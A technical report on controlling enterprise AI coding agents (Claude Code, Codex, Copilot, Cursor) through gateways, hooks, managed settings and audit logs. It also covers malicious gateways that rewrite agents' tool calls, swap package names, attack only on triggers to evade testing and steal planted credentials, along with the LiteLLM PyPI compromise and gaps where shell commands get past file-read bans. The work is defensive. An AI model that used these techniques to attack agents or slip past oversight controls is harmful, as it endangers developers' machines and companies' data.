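| Blocking sensitive prompts | Yes, with inference hooks and a scanner | A check before the text leaves the company |
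| Replacing sensitive values and restoring them | Partly, with client hooks | The same treatment for every agent that uses the gateway |
| Changing vendors without changing the agent | No | Yes |

The case for a proxy is strongest at a company that uses several vendors. The company can combine reports from the vendors' consoles to find out what a team spent last month, but no console can refuse a request because of what the team spent with another vendor. Enforcing a shared budget requires a checkpoint that all requests pass through.

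Inference hooks can't do replacement, but a company could imitate part of PayPal's method with client hooks on the laptop. One hook could mask names after the agent reads a file, and another could restore them in tool calls. According to Scripps AI Enablement's online guide *Hooks*, a type of hook added in May 2026 can also change the model's text as it appears on screen, so the developer could still see the real names. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* says managed hooks run in subagents too, so delegating work wouldn't avoid the masking.

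Client hooks can't mask what the developer types, though, and the company would have to build separate hooks for each agent. If developers use several agents, a gateway is a more practical place to mask text. For a company that uses only Claude Code, blocking a request or masking a file on the laptop may be enough.

PayPal's case for a gateway also depends partly on needs unrelated to coding. PayPal has hundreds of other AI uses, including voice calls, and hosts some models itself. A company that buys one coding agent from one vendor would have to do most of the same engineering work for a gateway with far fewer uses.

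### Concentrated risk

Sasidharan and colleagues warn that centralising access also concentrates risk. Their gateway can obtain credentials for every provider PayPal uses, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. They say its security has to meet the standard required for the most sensitive application it serves. A company that adds coding agents to a gateway built for low-risk experiments may therefore need to strengthen its security first.

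Keeping vendors' keys off laptops helps much less if an attacker takes control of the gateway. PayPal's gateway fetches secrets when it needs them instead of storing them in its code, but the attacker could still use its access to the providers and read prompts before the data loss prevention layer removes anything from them.

Mistakes also spread further in a shared gateway. A faulty budget rule could stop AI tools across the company rather than in just one application. PayPal's shadow mode reduces this danger for new rules. Administrators also can't approve their own requests, and if an updated policy fails to load, the gateway keeps using the last one that worked.

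## OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor: controls across several vendors

A gateway is most useful to a company that uses several vendors' agents, but only if those agents can send their traffic through it. Codex can when it runs on a developer's machine. GitHub Copilot can send only part of its traffic to a customer's gateway, and Cursor sends every request to its own servers first, even when the customer supplies the API key for the model.

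All three products also have built-in controls, which differ in strength. The details below on Codex date mostly from March to September 2026, and those on Copilot's content exclusion mostly from August and September 2026. The other details on Copilot, and everything on Cursor, describe the products in late 2025 and early 2026, so buyers should check them with the vendor.

### OpenAI Codex

Codex comes as a command-line program, a code editor extension, a desktop app and a cloud service. The cloud service runs the agent in containers that OpenAI manages, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The other versions run it on the developer's machine.

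#### Routing Codex through a gateway

On a developer's machine, Codex calls OpenAI's public API if it uses an API key and an address under `chatgpt.com` if it uses a ChatGPT login. A gateway has to allow for this difference. In April, thiscantbeserious (2026), a developer proposing a change to the Bifrost gateway, reported that OpenAI's API rejected ChatGPT logins sent through Bifrost because they lacked a required permission. Subscribers wanted the gateway's logs without buying API credits.

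The usual method is to define a custom model provider in Codex's configuration, as OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains. In Cloudflare's *OpenAI Codex*, the configuration contains the gateway's address and a command that fetches the developer's token. The gateway project agentgateway documents two alternatives to this command, a gateway key in an environment variable and the developer's OpenAI login. Stanford University IT's *OpenAI Codex CLI with AI API Gateway* gives similar instructions for the university's own gateway, with a personal key for each user.

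A cloned repository can't redirect this traffic, because Codex ignores any model address or provider set in a project's own configuration file and prints a warning. Developers can still change the address in their personal configuration file, so an administrator should set it in a managed layer.

If the gateway uses an OpenAI API key, the company pays for each token and loses some features. OpenAI's *Codex manual* lists GitHub code review and the Slack integration among the cloud features that don't work with an API key, and says that API key users get new models later.

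A gateway configured on laptops also doesn't affect Codex's cloud service. Some cloud work starts without a laptop, since OpenAI can automatically review code when someone opens a pull request (a proposed change to a repository).

A TLS-inspecting proxy can read the local traffic whichever login the developer uses, except for the items that OpenAI encrypts. The `CODEX_CA_CERTIFICATE` variable specifies where Codex can find the company's root certificate.

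#### Requirements and defaults

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* divides an administrator's settings into requirements, which developers can't override, and managed defaults, which Codex applies at startup but developers can change during a session.

Requirements can come from OpenAI's admin console, a macOS device-management profile or a file on the machine. Codex merges them setting by setting. If the console sets only the sandbox mode, the local file's rule about commands still applies. By default, Claude Code would ignore most of the local file here.

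If a developer belongs to two groups with different policies, Codex uses the first one that matches and ignores the other rather than merging them. An administrator who puts sandbox rules in one group's policy and approval rules in another's will leave some developers without the approval rules.

The main requirements concern the sandbox and approvals. The sandbox limits where commands can write and whether they can reach the network. The approval policy determines when Codex needs approval to act, for example to run a command outside the sandbox. An administrator can prohibit both the mode that removes the sandbox and the policy that never requests approval.

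Other requirements can:

- forbid commands that begin with particular words, or make Codex ask first
- prevent the agent from reading particular paths
- limit the network addresses that sandboxed commands can reach
- restrict MCP servers to an approved list, matching both the name and the command or address
- run the company's own hooks, even for developers who have turned hooks off

Some of these controls have gaps. When Codex runs natively on Windows, a ban on reading a path applies to its file tools but not to shell commands, so the agent could still print a forbidden file with a command. Codex also doesn't distribute the scripts that managed hooks run, so the company has to install them on each machine separately.

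#### The upload in the example session

In the example session from the first section, Codex's default sandbox would probably stop the upload of customer records, because network access is off unless someone enables it. Codex could then prompt the developer for approval to run the command outside the sandbox, and a developer used to approving requests might agree.

OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff use Codex. The company allows expected network destinations, blocks some others, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A second agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox and can approve low-risk ones without interrupting the developer.

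An administrator can write part of that reviewer's policy in ordinary language. One of OpenAI's sample instructions is to treat uploads to unapproved file-sharing services as high risk, which would suit the example well. The reviewer could recognise an upload to a website that nobody had thought to block. But it relies on a model's judgment, and OpenAI's account of its own use gives no error rate, so a company that wants to keep customer records from leaving should also restrict network access.

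None of this keeps the records from OpenAI, which receives the file's text before the model suggests the upload.

#### When the policy doesn't load

Codex downloads console requirements when a developer signs in with a Business or Enterprise account. It uses a saved copy if it has a valid one. If it has no valid copy and the download fails, Codex continues without the console's requirements, according to OpenAI's documentation from June 2026.

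Codex's source code has at some point described the opposite rule, under which a failed download blocks these accounts. A company should therefore test the version it installs by deleting the saved copy and blocking the download. It should also put the important requirements in a file on each machine, which Codex can read without the network. The console's policy can override that file only where both configure the same setting.

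A determined developer can still avoid the requirements. According to *Cache cloud requirements* (gt-oai, 2026), Codex signs its saved copy of them and replaces it after an hour, which prevents simple tampering. gt-oai considers determined circumvention "outside of our threat model", since anyone could compile Codex without the checks. Anthropic takes much the same position on Claude Code's console policy.

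#### Codex's records

According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Codex Best Practice*, Codex's audit data is split across three systems. Analytics show how much people use Codex, the Compliance API supports investigations, and OpenTelemetry shows what the agent is doing as it works.

OpenAI's *Governance* lists prompts, responses, the user, the time, the model and token counts among the contents of the Compliance API. It doesn't list tool calls separately. The OpenTelemetry export includes tool results, approval decisions and the network connections that Codex allowed or refused. A company investigating the upload would therefore want both sources, and would want to test whether the Compliance API includes the command.

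PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case*, which was online in May 2026, quoted OpenAI as saying that the Compliance API did not cover local usage. That advice is out of date. By September, OpenAI said the API covered the command-line program and the editor extension as well as cloud use.

Whether a Codex session appears in the compliance logs probably still depends on how the user logs in. OpenAI forces its own staff to sign in to its ChatGPT workspace, partly so that the logs include their Codex activity. A session that uses an API key through a gateway isn't tied to a workspace and may be missing from the logs, so the company should run a test session before relying on them.

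OpenAI announced in December 2025 that the logs would be available within minutes, as files that can't be changed afterwards. It keeps them for only 30 days and tells customers who need longer retention to download them continuously. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, the documentation for a product that copies the logs to a customer's own database, gives the same limit. A company that discovers a leak after six weeks won't have the logs from the time of the leak unless it had already downloaded them.

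PromptArmor points out that administrators configure OpenTelemetry through managed defaults, so a developer can change the settings during a session. It suggests using a managed hook instead, which is sensible if the company needs a record that developers can't easily turn off.

The company has less choice for cloud tasks. Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs* explains that these tasks send no telemetry from a device, so the vendor's log is the only source of their token counts, and it arrives too late for the company to use it to block anything.

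OpenAI had no counterpart to Anthropic's inference hooks when Levi compared vendors in August. A managed hook on the laptop can get a decision from a company server before a tool call, but a modified copy of Codex could skip the hook.

### GitHub Copilot

Copilot suggests code as a developer types, answers questions in a chat window and works as an agent in the editor, on the command line and in GitHub's cloud. Requests normally go to GitHub, which forwards them to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another supplier.

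Developers can connect some Copilot features to a model of their choice. In Visual Studio Code, for example, a developer can supply a key for another provider and use that provider's models for chat, including agent mode. As of late 2025, inline suggestions and some supporting requests still went to GitHub. A gateway connected this way would therefore inspect the agent's main requests but miss the code that Copilot sends while the developer types.

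#### Network and account controls

GitHub Copilot uses different host names for its individual, Business and Enterprise plans. A company that wants to exclude personal accounts can therefore set its firewall to allow its own plan and block the individual one, without decrypting any traffic. This works only on networks the company controls.

Copilot's policies depend on the account a developer signs in with. An organisation's owners can decide which Copilot features and models its members use, but those choices don't bind a developer who signs in with a personal subscription. Switching accounts can be as simple as setting an environment variable. Copilot CLI, the command-line version, accepts a login token from any of three such variables, according to GitHub's *Command-line commands*.

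Copilot can also work behind a TLS-inspecting proxy because it reads root certificates from the operating system's trust store. The proxy would intercept the inline suggestions that a gateway misses, but it would have to parse the format Copilot uses to exchange data with GitHub, which GitHub can change whenever it updates the product.

#### Content exclusion

Content exclusion is Copilot's closest equivalent to a ban on reading a path. An administrator lists files or folders in the settings of a repository, an organisation or an enterprise, and Copilot is supposed to ignore them. The feature requires a Business or Enterprise plan.

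For a long time, Copilot's content exclusion didn't cover the features where it matters most. A post on DEV Community describes a user who excluded a folder and then gave Copilot's cloud agent a task on a branch containing that folder. The agent could read every file in it. Another user explained that this was a documented limitation that also applied to Copilot CLI and to agent mode in editors.

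The position has since improved for some features:

| Copilot feature | Does content exclusion apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Inline suggestions and ordinary chat in most editors | Yes |
| Code review on the GitHub website | Yes |
| Copilot app and Copilot CLI | Yes, since 2 September 2026 |
| Edit and agent modes in editors | No, as of August 2026 |
| Cloud agent | No, as of early 2026 |

GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced support for content exclusion in the app and CLI in September. In August, GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* still said that the CLI didn't support it, so an administrator who finds that older text should rely on the September announcement. The announcement doesn't extend the feature to editors' agent mode, which GitHub listed as unsupported in August, or to the cloud agent.

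As a result, a developer who asks the agent in a terminal about an excluded file should get no help with it, while the agent in the same developer's editor may read the file and send it to a model.

It is also unclear whether exclusion applies when the CLI agent reads a file with a shell command instead of its own file tool. An administrator can test this by putting an unusual phrase in an excluded file and asking the agent to print the file with a shell command. If the phrase appears in the answer, exclusion is not enforced on shell commands.

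A reply on Microsoft Tech Community, written before the September change, advises companies to keep sensitive data out of the working folder and to assume that an agent can read whatever the developer can. That is still good advice. In the example session, a rule against copying customer exports into repositories would have prevented the leak in every product.

#### Copilot's records

GitHub's audit log includes changes to Copilot's settings and licences, such as an administrator enabling a model, and some of what Copilot's agents do on GitHub. As of late 2025, it kept events for 180 days and left out the prompts that developers sent from their own machines, so it could not show that a developer's agent had sent a customer file to a model.

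To record prompts, a company needs its own collection point, such as a TLS-inspecting proxy or a hook. GitHub introduced hooks for Copilot CLI and the cloud agent in early 2026. These hooks can block a tool call, but their configuration was stored in the repository, where a developer could edit it.

### Cursor

Cursor is a code editor built around an agent and uses models from several companies. The editor sends requests to Cursor's servers, which build the final prompt and forward it to the model provider. As of late 2025, requests went through Cursor's servers even when customers used their own API key from a model provider.

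Supplying a key therefore changes who bills the customer for the model, but requests still pass through Cursor. It can also weaken the privacy terms, because Cursor's zero-retention agreements with model suppliers didn't apply to requests made with the customer's key. The customer had to rely on its own contract with the supplier.

Cursor let users replace the address of OpenAI's API with another, such as a gateway's, but Cursor's servers made the call to that address. The gateway therefore had to be reachable from the internet, and it received the text only after Cursor had. It could keep a customer's records from the model supplier, but not from Cursor. Requests to Cursor's own model for completing code as the developer types never reached the gateway, because that model didn't use the custom key.

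Cursor can also cause trouble for a TLS-inspecting proxy because it streams replies over HTTP/2, which some corporate proxies handle badly. Administrators should try Cursor's setting for falling back to HTTP/1.1 before exempting it from inspection.

#### Privacy mode

Cursor's privacy mode limits what happens to code after it leaves the laptop. When the mode is on, Cursor promises that neither it nor its model suppliers will train on the customer's code, and the suppliers agree not to keep the code. An administrator can enforce privacy mode for a whole team.

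Cursor's privacy mode does not inspect or block anything. The customer records in the example session would still go to Cursor and then to the model. Cursor can also store some code to run particular features, such as cloud agents, which need a copy of the repository. Privacy mode works best as a contractual protection alongside technical controls.

#### Hooks and audit logs

Cursor added hooks in September 2025. They can run when the developer submits a prompt, before the agent runs a shell command or calls an MCP tool, before it reads a file, and after it edits one. Enterprise customers can distribute them through device management or from Cursor's console.

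The file-reading hook is the most useful for the example. Cursor gives it the file's contents, so a script can scan them and refuse the read before the text leaves the machine. The agent could also print the file with a shell command, so the company would need a rule for the shell-command hook too.

Cursor's audit log, an Enterprise feature, covers administrative events such as sign-ins and settings changes, but not conversations with the agent. A company can record those by having Cursor's hooks send events to a logging server, but it then has to maintain the hook scripts on every machine.

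### The three products compared

The date in each heading shows how current the answers are.

| Question | Codex (March to September 2026) | GitHub Copilot (late 2025 to September 2026) | Cursor (late 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which servers receive requests? | OpenAI's, or the customer's gateway | GitHub's, then the model supplier's | Cursor's, then the model supplier's |
| Can a customer's gateway receive them? | Yes on the developer's machine, no for cloud tasks | For some features, such as chat with a custom model | Only after Cursor's servers, and only for some models |
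| Does it work behind a TLS-inspecting proxy? | Yes, with the company's certificate | Yes, with the company's certificate | Usually, though it may need the older HTTP version |
| What can an administrator enforce? | Sandbox, approvals, commands, file reads, network addresses, MCP servers and hooks | Features, models and content exclusion, with gaps for agents | Privacy mode and hooks |
| What can the customer export? | Prompts and responses for 30 days, plus tool activity through OpenTelemetry | Administrative events and some agent activity, without local prompts | Administrative events, plus whatever hooks collect |
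| Can a customer's server give an inline verdict at the vendor? | No | None known | None known |

The last row is less certain for Copilot and Cursor because Levi compared model vendors, and GitHub and Cursor mostly resell other companies' models. A buyer should ask both companies about that row.

### One policy in four products

A company that also uses Claude Code has four products to configure. Suppose it decides that no agent may read `.env` files, which often contain passwords. The administrator would need:

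- a permission rule in Claude Code's `managed-settings.json`
- a `deny_read` entry in Codex's `requirements.toml`
- a content exclusion in Copilot's settings on GitHub
- a Cursor hook, or an entry in `.cursorignore`, Cursor's list of files to ignore

These controls provide different levels of protection. Codex can apply its rule to shell commands through the sandbox, except on native Windows. Copilot's exclusion didn't cover agent mode in editors as of August. Cursor warned in 2025 that `.cursorignore` couldn't stop the agent's terminal commands from reading a listed file. The statement "agents cannot read password files" in a policy document would be accurate for some developers and wrong for others, depending on which program they use.

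PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* can reduce some of the clerical work by producing policy files for Claude Code and Codex from one web page. The administrator still has to test each file, because two settings with similar names may block different things.

Responsibility can also be divided awkwardly. *Codex Enterprise Admin Guide* (Vaughan, 2026) describes separate roles for the ChatGPT workspace owner, the Codex administrator and the person handling security and compliance. Copilot's settings belong to the owners of the GitHub organisation, who may be in a different department. When a developer leaves, someone has to make sure that all of these accounts are closed and that any API keys the developer created are revoked.

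#### Answering an auditor

The differences are most obvious when someone asks for old records. Future AGI's *Enterprise Controls for All CLI Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who wants every prompt containing "PCI" (the payment card industry's security rules) that one developer sent between March and April.

If the auditor asks in June, the company could use Anthropic's transcripts for any Claude Code sessions that the Compliance API covered at the time. For Codex, it would need to have downloaded OpenAI's logs before they expired. GitHub's audit log would still go back far enough but would not include local prompts. For Cursor, the company would have only what its hooks had saved.

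A company that has all four sets of records still has to combine them. A Codex log identifies a ChatGPT workspace and user, while GitHub's log uses a GitHub account name, which often doesn't resemble a work email address. The company should build a table that links these identities before an investigation starts. The vendors' retention periods range from 30 days to six years, so the company should also copy every log to one place and keep them all for the same period.

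### The argument for one gateway

Future AGI, which sells a gateway, argues that companies should stop trying to choose a single agent. It claims that any engineering organisation with more than 500 developers uses at least three coding agents, one of them unapproved. It cites no survey to support the number, but it is plausible that large organisations use several agents, some without approval, since developers have strong preferences and a new agent takes minutes to install.

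It proposes to "standardize the control plane, not the agent". Developers would keep their tools, but every agent would send its requests through the same gateway, so one set of rules for access, spending, logging, scanning and model choice would apply to all of them.

A shared gateway would solve several of the problems above. The company could answer the auditor's question by searching one log. It would choose how long to keep the records and could stop sensitive data from reaching the model supplier. Revoking a developer's gateway key would end their access through every agent that uses the gateway. The company could also apply its existing rules to a new agent by connecting that agent to the gateway.

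A common log can also show waste that separate bills don't show. Future AGI describes an automated agent that resends the same 90,000-token request six times after an error, and says that fixing the fault cuts spending by 4%. The case appears to be an illustration, but a record organised by session would make such a loop easy to find. The company also claims broader savings of 15 to 30% per quarter, but the article gives no data to support this claim, which helps to sell the company's product.

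The argument is strongest for companies whose agents all accept a custom address, such as Claude Code and local Codex. Those companies get one detector and one log without losing much coverage, but they still have to manage two request formats and two sets of lost features.

### Where a shared gateway leaves gaps

Future AGI's diagram shows Cursor, Copilot and the others connecting to the gateway through `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, `OPENAI_BASE_URL` "and equivalents". It gives no set-up instructions for Cursor and doesn't mention the main difficulty, which is that requests still pass through Cursor's servers when its equivalent setting is used. For Copilot, the diagram specifies the version in which customers bring their own model, which leaves out the features that still use GitHub's models.

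Suppose a company has 1,000 developers, of whom 400 use Claude Code, 300 use Codex and 300 use Cursor, all sending requests at the same rate per person. The gateway covers Claude Code and local Codex, but not Cursor or Codex cloud tasks. If a quarter of Codex requests come from cloud tasks, the gateway inspects 40% + (30% × 0.75) = 62.5% of all requests, even when every laptop has the right settings. A dashboard built on the gateway's log would omit the other 37.5%.

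Connecting Cursor through its custom address would raise the figure but lower the quality of the record. The requests would arrive from Cursor's servers, so the gateway could attribute them to individuals only if each developer had a separate key. The company's code would also reach Cursor before the company's own scanner checked it.

The gateway can't reliably tell agents apart either. Future AGI says its product recognises an agent by its headers and the shape of its requests, and calls the result an analytics tag rather than a security boundary. A rule that gives one agent more freedom than another should therefore depend on the developer's identity, or on a separate key for each agent, rather than on that tag.

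Future AGI also acknowledges that tool calls don't pass through the gateway, and leaves them to a separate policy program on each workstation. A company that buys the gateway to avoid managing four sets of device settings will still need those settings to control commands and file access.

A TLS-inspecting proxy fills some of the gaps because it can read Copilot and Cursor traffic. It can't inspect cloud tasks, and it has to interpret formats the vendors designed for their own products. If an update changes a format, the proxy may keep passing requests even though the scanner no longer finds the text in them. The company would need to send a test phrase after each update to detect this failure.

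#### Sharing the scanner instead

A company that uses coding agents from several vendors can get part of the benefit of routing every request through one server without actually doing so. It can run one scanning service and have each product call it wherever that product allows a check. The gateway would call it for local Codex, inference hooks for Claude Enterprise, and client hooks for Cursor. All three would then use the same detector and list of forbidden data, and the verdicts would go to one log.

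The company would have to write a small adapter for each product and decide what each one does when the scanner is down. Anthropic's inference hooks, for instance, allow the request by default, so if the company kept every product's default, the same outage could let requests through in one product and block them in another. The adapters on laptops would also be easier to remove than the check at the gateway.

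If a feature supports neither a gateway nor a dependable hook, the company has to decide whether to permit it. It could allow Copilot's inline suggestions everywhere but block its agent mode in repositories that contain customer data, and turn off Codex's cloud service for the teams that work on those repositories. Future AGI is probably right that banning an agent outright causes resentment, but a ban limited to a few sensitive repositories is easier to justify, and it gives developers a reason to choose an agent the company can inspect.

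## Malicious and compromised gateways

Routing every agent's traffic through one gateway lets whoever controls the gateway read what the agents send and change what they receive. A company needs this access to block or mask data, but a dishonest operator or an intruder would have it too.

### What a gateway can do to a session

Because the agent's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, the gateway handles requests and replies in plain text. The agent can check that it has reached the right gateway, but not that the gateway passed on the model's reply unchanged. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) points out that no provider enforces a cryptographic check along the whole path from the model to the client.

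They studied four attacks, which Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, summarise as follows:

- The gateway rewrites a tool call. The model might ask to run the project's tests, and the laptop would receive a command that uploads the developer's keys.
- It changes the name of a package in an install command to that of a malicious package with a similar name. A rule that checks only the web domain won't catch this, because the package can come from the usual registry.
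- It attacks only when a certain tool or keyword appears, or after a certain number of requests, so anyone who tests it briefly finds nothing wrong.
- It copies passwords and keys from the requests. The replies don't change, so the client has nothing to detect.

A coding agent is an especially good target because its commands run with the developer's permissions. A developer who is asked to approve an altered command may notice something odd, but when the agent works without asking, nobody reads the command before it runs. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) tested 400 handmade malicious samples on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, and found the attacks particularly effective when the agents had the most autonomy.

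### The measurement of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues also looked for these attacks in public routers, which are gateways that sell or share access to several providers' models. They bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They checked whether the routers altered tool calls or misused credentials that the researchers had planted.

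| Behaviour | Routers |
| --- | --- |
| Injected malicious code | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Used triggers to avoid detection | 2 |
| Touched a planted Amazon Web Services (AWS) credential | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency using a planted key | 1 |

About 2% of the routers injected code, and 4% touched an AWS credential. These are probably underestimates because the definitions were strict. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* quotes the definitions, which counted a router as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or dependency that an attacker controlled, and as touching an AWS credential only if somebody later used that credential. A router that stored credentials for later, or waited for a trigger the researchers never set off, would not have been counted. The study also can't show whether paid routers are safer, since one bad router among the 28 paid ones is too few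 for a comparison.

An honest router can also expose its users if it forwards their traffic through a stolen key or somebody else's server. To study this, the researchers leaked an OpenAI key, which strangers used to generate 100 million tokens. They also set up poorly secured decoys, which processed 2 billion tokens and received 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 sessions, the agent was already running in "YOLO mode", where it acts without asking for approval. An attacker in the researchers' position could have sent commands to those agents.

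*What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a November study, had a more reassuring result. It examined 1,686 replies to coding and set-up requests sent through relays, another name for these routers, and confirmed no injections. Its detector flagged some replies, but two authors reviewed them and found harmless causes, such as legitimate packages and errors in reading shell commands. The study's upper limit for the rate of confirmed injections in the requests it measured is 0.18%, at 95% confidence.

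The two results are compatible because one counts replies and the other counts routers. If 2.1% of routers inject code, a random sample of 20 would have about a 65% chance of including none of them. A router that attacks only selected users could also pass thousands of ordinary tests. The November study suggests that most replies from these services are safe, but one bad reply can be enough for a developer to lose control of a laptop.

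#### Resale routers and company gateways

Neither study measured the risk of a company's own gateway. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* notes that Liu and colleagues excluded enterprise and invite-only systems and drew most of their sample from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities.

The resale business also attracts dishonest operators. Simon Willison, summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, explains that resellers offer large discounts by abusing free trials, routing requests through unprotected support bots or using stolen credit cards. Someone who gets model access by fraud may also be willing to steal customers' keys. The resellers mostly run one-api and its offshoot new-api, which Willison describes as legitimate products. A company could run the same software safely, so the main difference is who operates it.

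An established gateway seller falls somewhere in between. It is under contract and has a reputation to protect, but it has the same technical access as a reseller, and the customer's agents can't verify what it does with the traffic.

Resale routers still matter to an employer because a developer could point a work agent at one to save money. The provider lock described in the gateway configuration section, or a network block on unknown services, would help prevent this. A developer can also reach a hostile gateway unintentionally. In early 2026, researchers found that settings in a repository could redirect Claude Code's traffic, so opening a stranger's project could have been enough to expose that traffic. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw, but only for developers who have installed the update.

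### The LiteLLM compromise

A company that runs its own gateway still has to trust the people who write the software. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the third-party gateway mentioned earlier, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry that developers use to install Python software.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists the compromised versions as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software. According to PyPI, the compromise of Trivy exposed a token for publishing packages. The attacker uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. The public source code was clean, so a company that reviewed only the source would have missed the malicious code.

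Both versions contained malicious code in the gateway's server program. Version 1.82.8 also added a startup file of a kind that Python reads every time it runs, so the malware could start even if nobody launched the gateway. It searched the machine for:

- environment variables, which often contain API keys
- SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and code repositories
- credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds
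- access tokens for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers
- database passwords

It then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says the malware also spread to Kubernetes clusters. FutureSearch also says that it was the first to report the malware to PyPI and that hundreds of bots flooded the public GitHub discussion of the problem. None of these accounts mentions altered tool calls or copied prompts. The attacker was after credentials, which gateway servers often hold.

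#### How long the packages were available

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine.

PyPI's figure is more credible than LiteLLM's 40 minutes. PyPI says the first report of malware arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when those 40 minutes would already have ended. The download count also supports PyPI's figure. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or about 68,000 in 40 minutes across all versions, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone. Many of these were probably automated, so the number of affected companies would be much lower.

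LiteLLM cautiously warns anyone who installed or upgraded the package up to 16:00 UTC, but the scanning scripts on the same page search only until 12:44 UTC by default. If the 2 hours and 32 minutes began at 10:39, the packages remained available until 13:11, so a company should extend the search before relying on a clean result.

#### Who was affected

Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, were not affected. The image specifies exact versions of its components, so it did not pick up the new releases. LiteLLM's cloud service was also unaffected. People were at risk if they installed the package from PyPI without specifying an exact version, or if their other software did so for them, which could include developers who had never heard of LiteLLM.

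This weakens the incident as evidence against gateways, because a company that avoided the gateway could still have installed the malware through another tool. However, a machine that ran the malicious gateway probably held credentials for several model providers. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, emphasises how much the attacker could reach by compromising one package.

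LiteLLM told users to replace every credential on affected machines. It replaced its own maintainers' credentials, hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate, and published a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt release system. It also began signing its Docker images so customers can check where they came from. According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), its team checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of the attack, and an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the work.

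### Self-hosting, pinned versions and checks on the laptop

A company that runs its own gateway has no outside operator, but it has to patch the software, protect the gateway's credentials and control which employees can change it.

The company also needs to control when new code arrives. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs during the attack took the latest version automatically. A lock file prevents this by listing exact versions with checksums, which are codes that change if anyone alters the package. A list of version numbers alone, such as the output of `pip freeze`, is weaker because it has no checksums.

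PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both LiteLLM releases by a wide margin. On a developer's laptop, it might also stop a malicious gateway from substituting a newly published package.

Both methods delay security fixes. PyPI advises companies to scan for known vulnerabilities and let urgent fixes skip the cooldown, as the update tools Dependabot and Renovate do by default. Companies that delay gateway updates may also have to delay new versions of Claude Code that depend on them.

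Companies can also check replies on the laptop. Liu and colleagues evaluated a rule-based gate that blocks a command when the check fails, a detector for unusual replies, and a log that nobody can edit afterwards. According to Xie and colleagues, the study found that an attacker could evade all three. A client hook would have much the same weakness because it receives only the altered command and has no original to compare it with. The hook can still block obviously dangerous commands, and a sandbox limits what a bad command can reach, but neither stops the gateway from reading a secret the agent has already sent.

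### Gateways sealed in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues propose preventing the gateway's operator from reading the traffic. Their prototype, AEGIS, handles the text inside an Amazon Nitro Enclave, an isolated area of a server whose memory even the server's administrator can't read.

1. The operator publishes the source code of the program that runs in the enclave and records the release in a public log.
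2. The client, or a coding agent working for it, reviews the code and builds it. The build produces a measurement, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of that exact program.
3. Before a session, a small program on the client's machine asks the enclave for an attestation. This is a statement, signed by the hardware platform, that contains the measurement of the running program and identifies the current connection.
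4. If the measurement matches, the client sends its request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The enclave forwards the request text unchanged to a provider on a fixed list, and returns the reply unchanged.

Software outside the enclave handles sign-in, billing and the choice of provider account. It receives token counts and timings but no text. In the researchers' tests, all four attacks worked against an ordinary gateway and failed against AEGIS.

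#### The cost of sealing

To measure the delay, the researchers replaced the provider with a local stand-in that replied immediately.

| Case | Added delay |
| --- | --- |
| Small request through the sealed relay | 5.7 ms (median) |
| Small request through the same relay without an enclave | 3.7 ms (median) |
| 1 MB request through the sealed relay | 52 ms (median) |
| 4 MB request through the sealed relay | 183 ms (median) |
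| Opening a sealed session | 12 ms, once |

Sealing therefore accounts for 2 milliseconds of the delay on a small request. This delay grows with the size of the request because the gateway has to encrypt and copy every byte, so long coding sessions would be delayed most. But the typical request to a real provider took around a second in the researchers' tests, so few developers would notice 52 milliseconds.

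Maintenance is the larger burden because each change to the trusted program needs a new review. The program has only 851 lines, which makes a review practical. When the researchers planted ten faults in a small test version, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. That is encouraging, but a skilled attacker would try to make a fault harder to find than the planted ones.

AEGIS forwards only headers on an approved list, which could be awkward for Claude Code because its headers change often. A new Claude Code header would probably require a new version of the sealed program. The prototype's tests with real providers covered request formats from OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google, but not Anthropic's own.

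#### A sealed relay can't inspect

AEGIS also prevents the gateway's owner from inspecting the traffic. The enclave never logs or changes the text, and software outside the enclave can't read it, so a company couldn't use AEGIS to find customer records or block an upload command. In the example session, AEGIS would carry the customer export to the model intact and without the company seeing it.

Xie and colleagues regard this as a strength because they treat the operator as the attacker. They argue that rewriting text could break tool calls, and that any extra code in the enclave would make it harder to review. Both points are sound, but an employer that buys a gateway for data loss prevention is itself the operator and wants to read the traffic.

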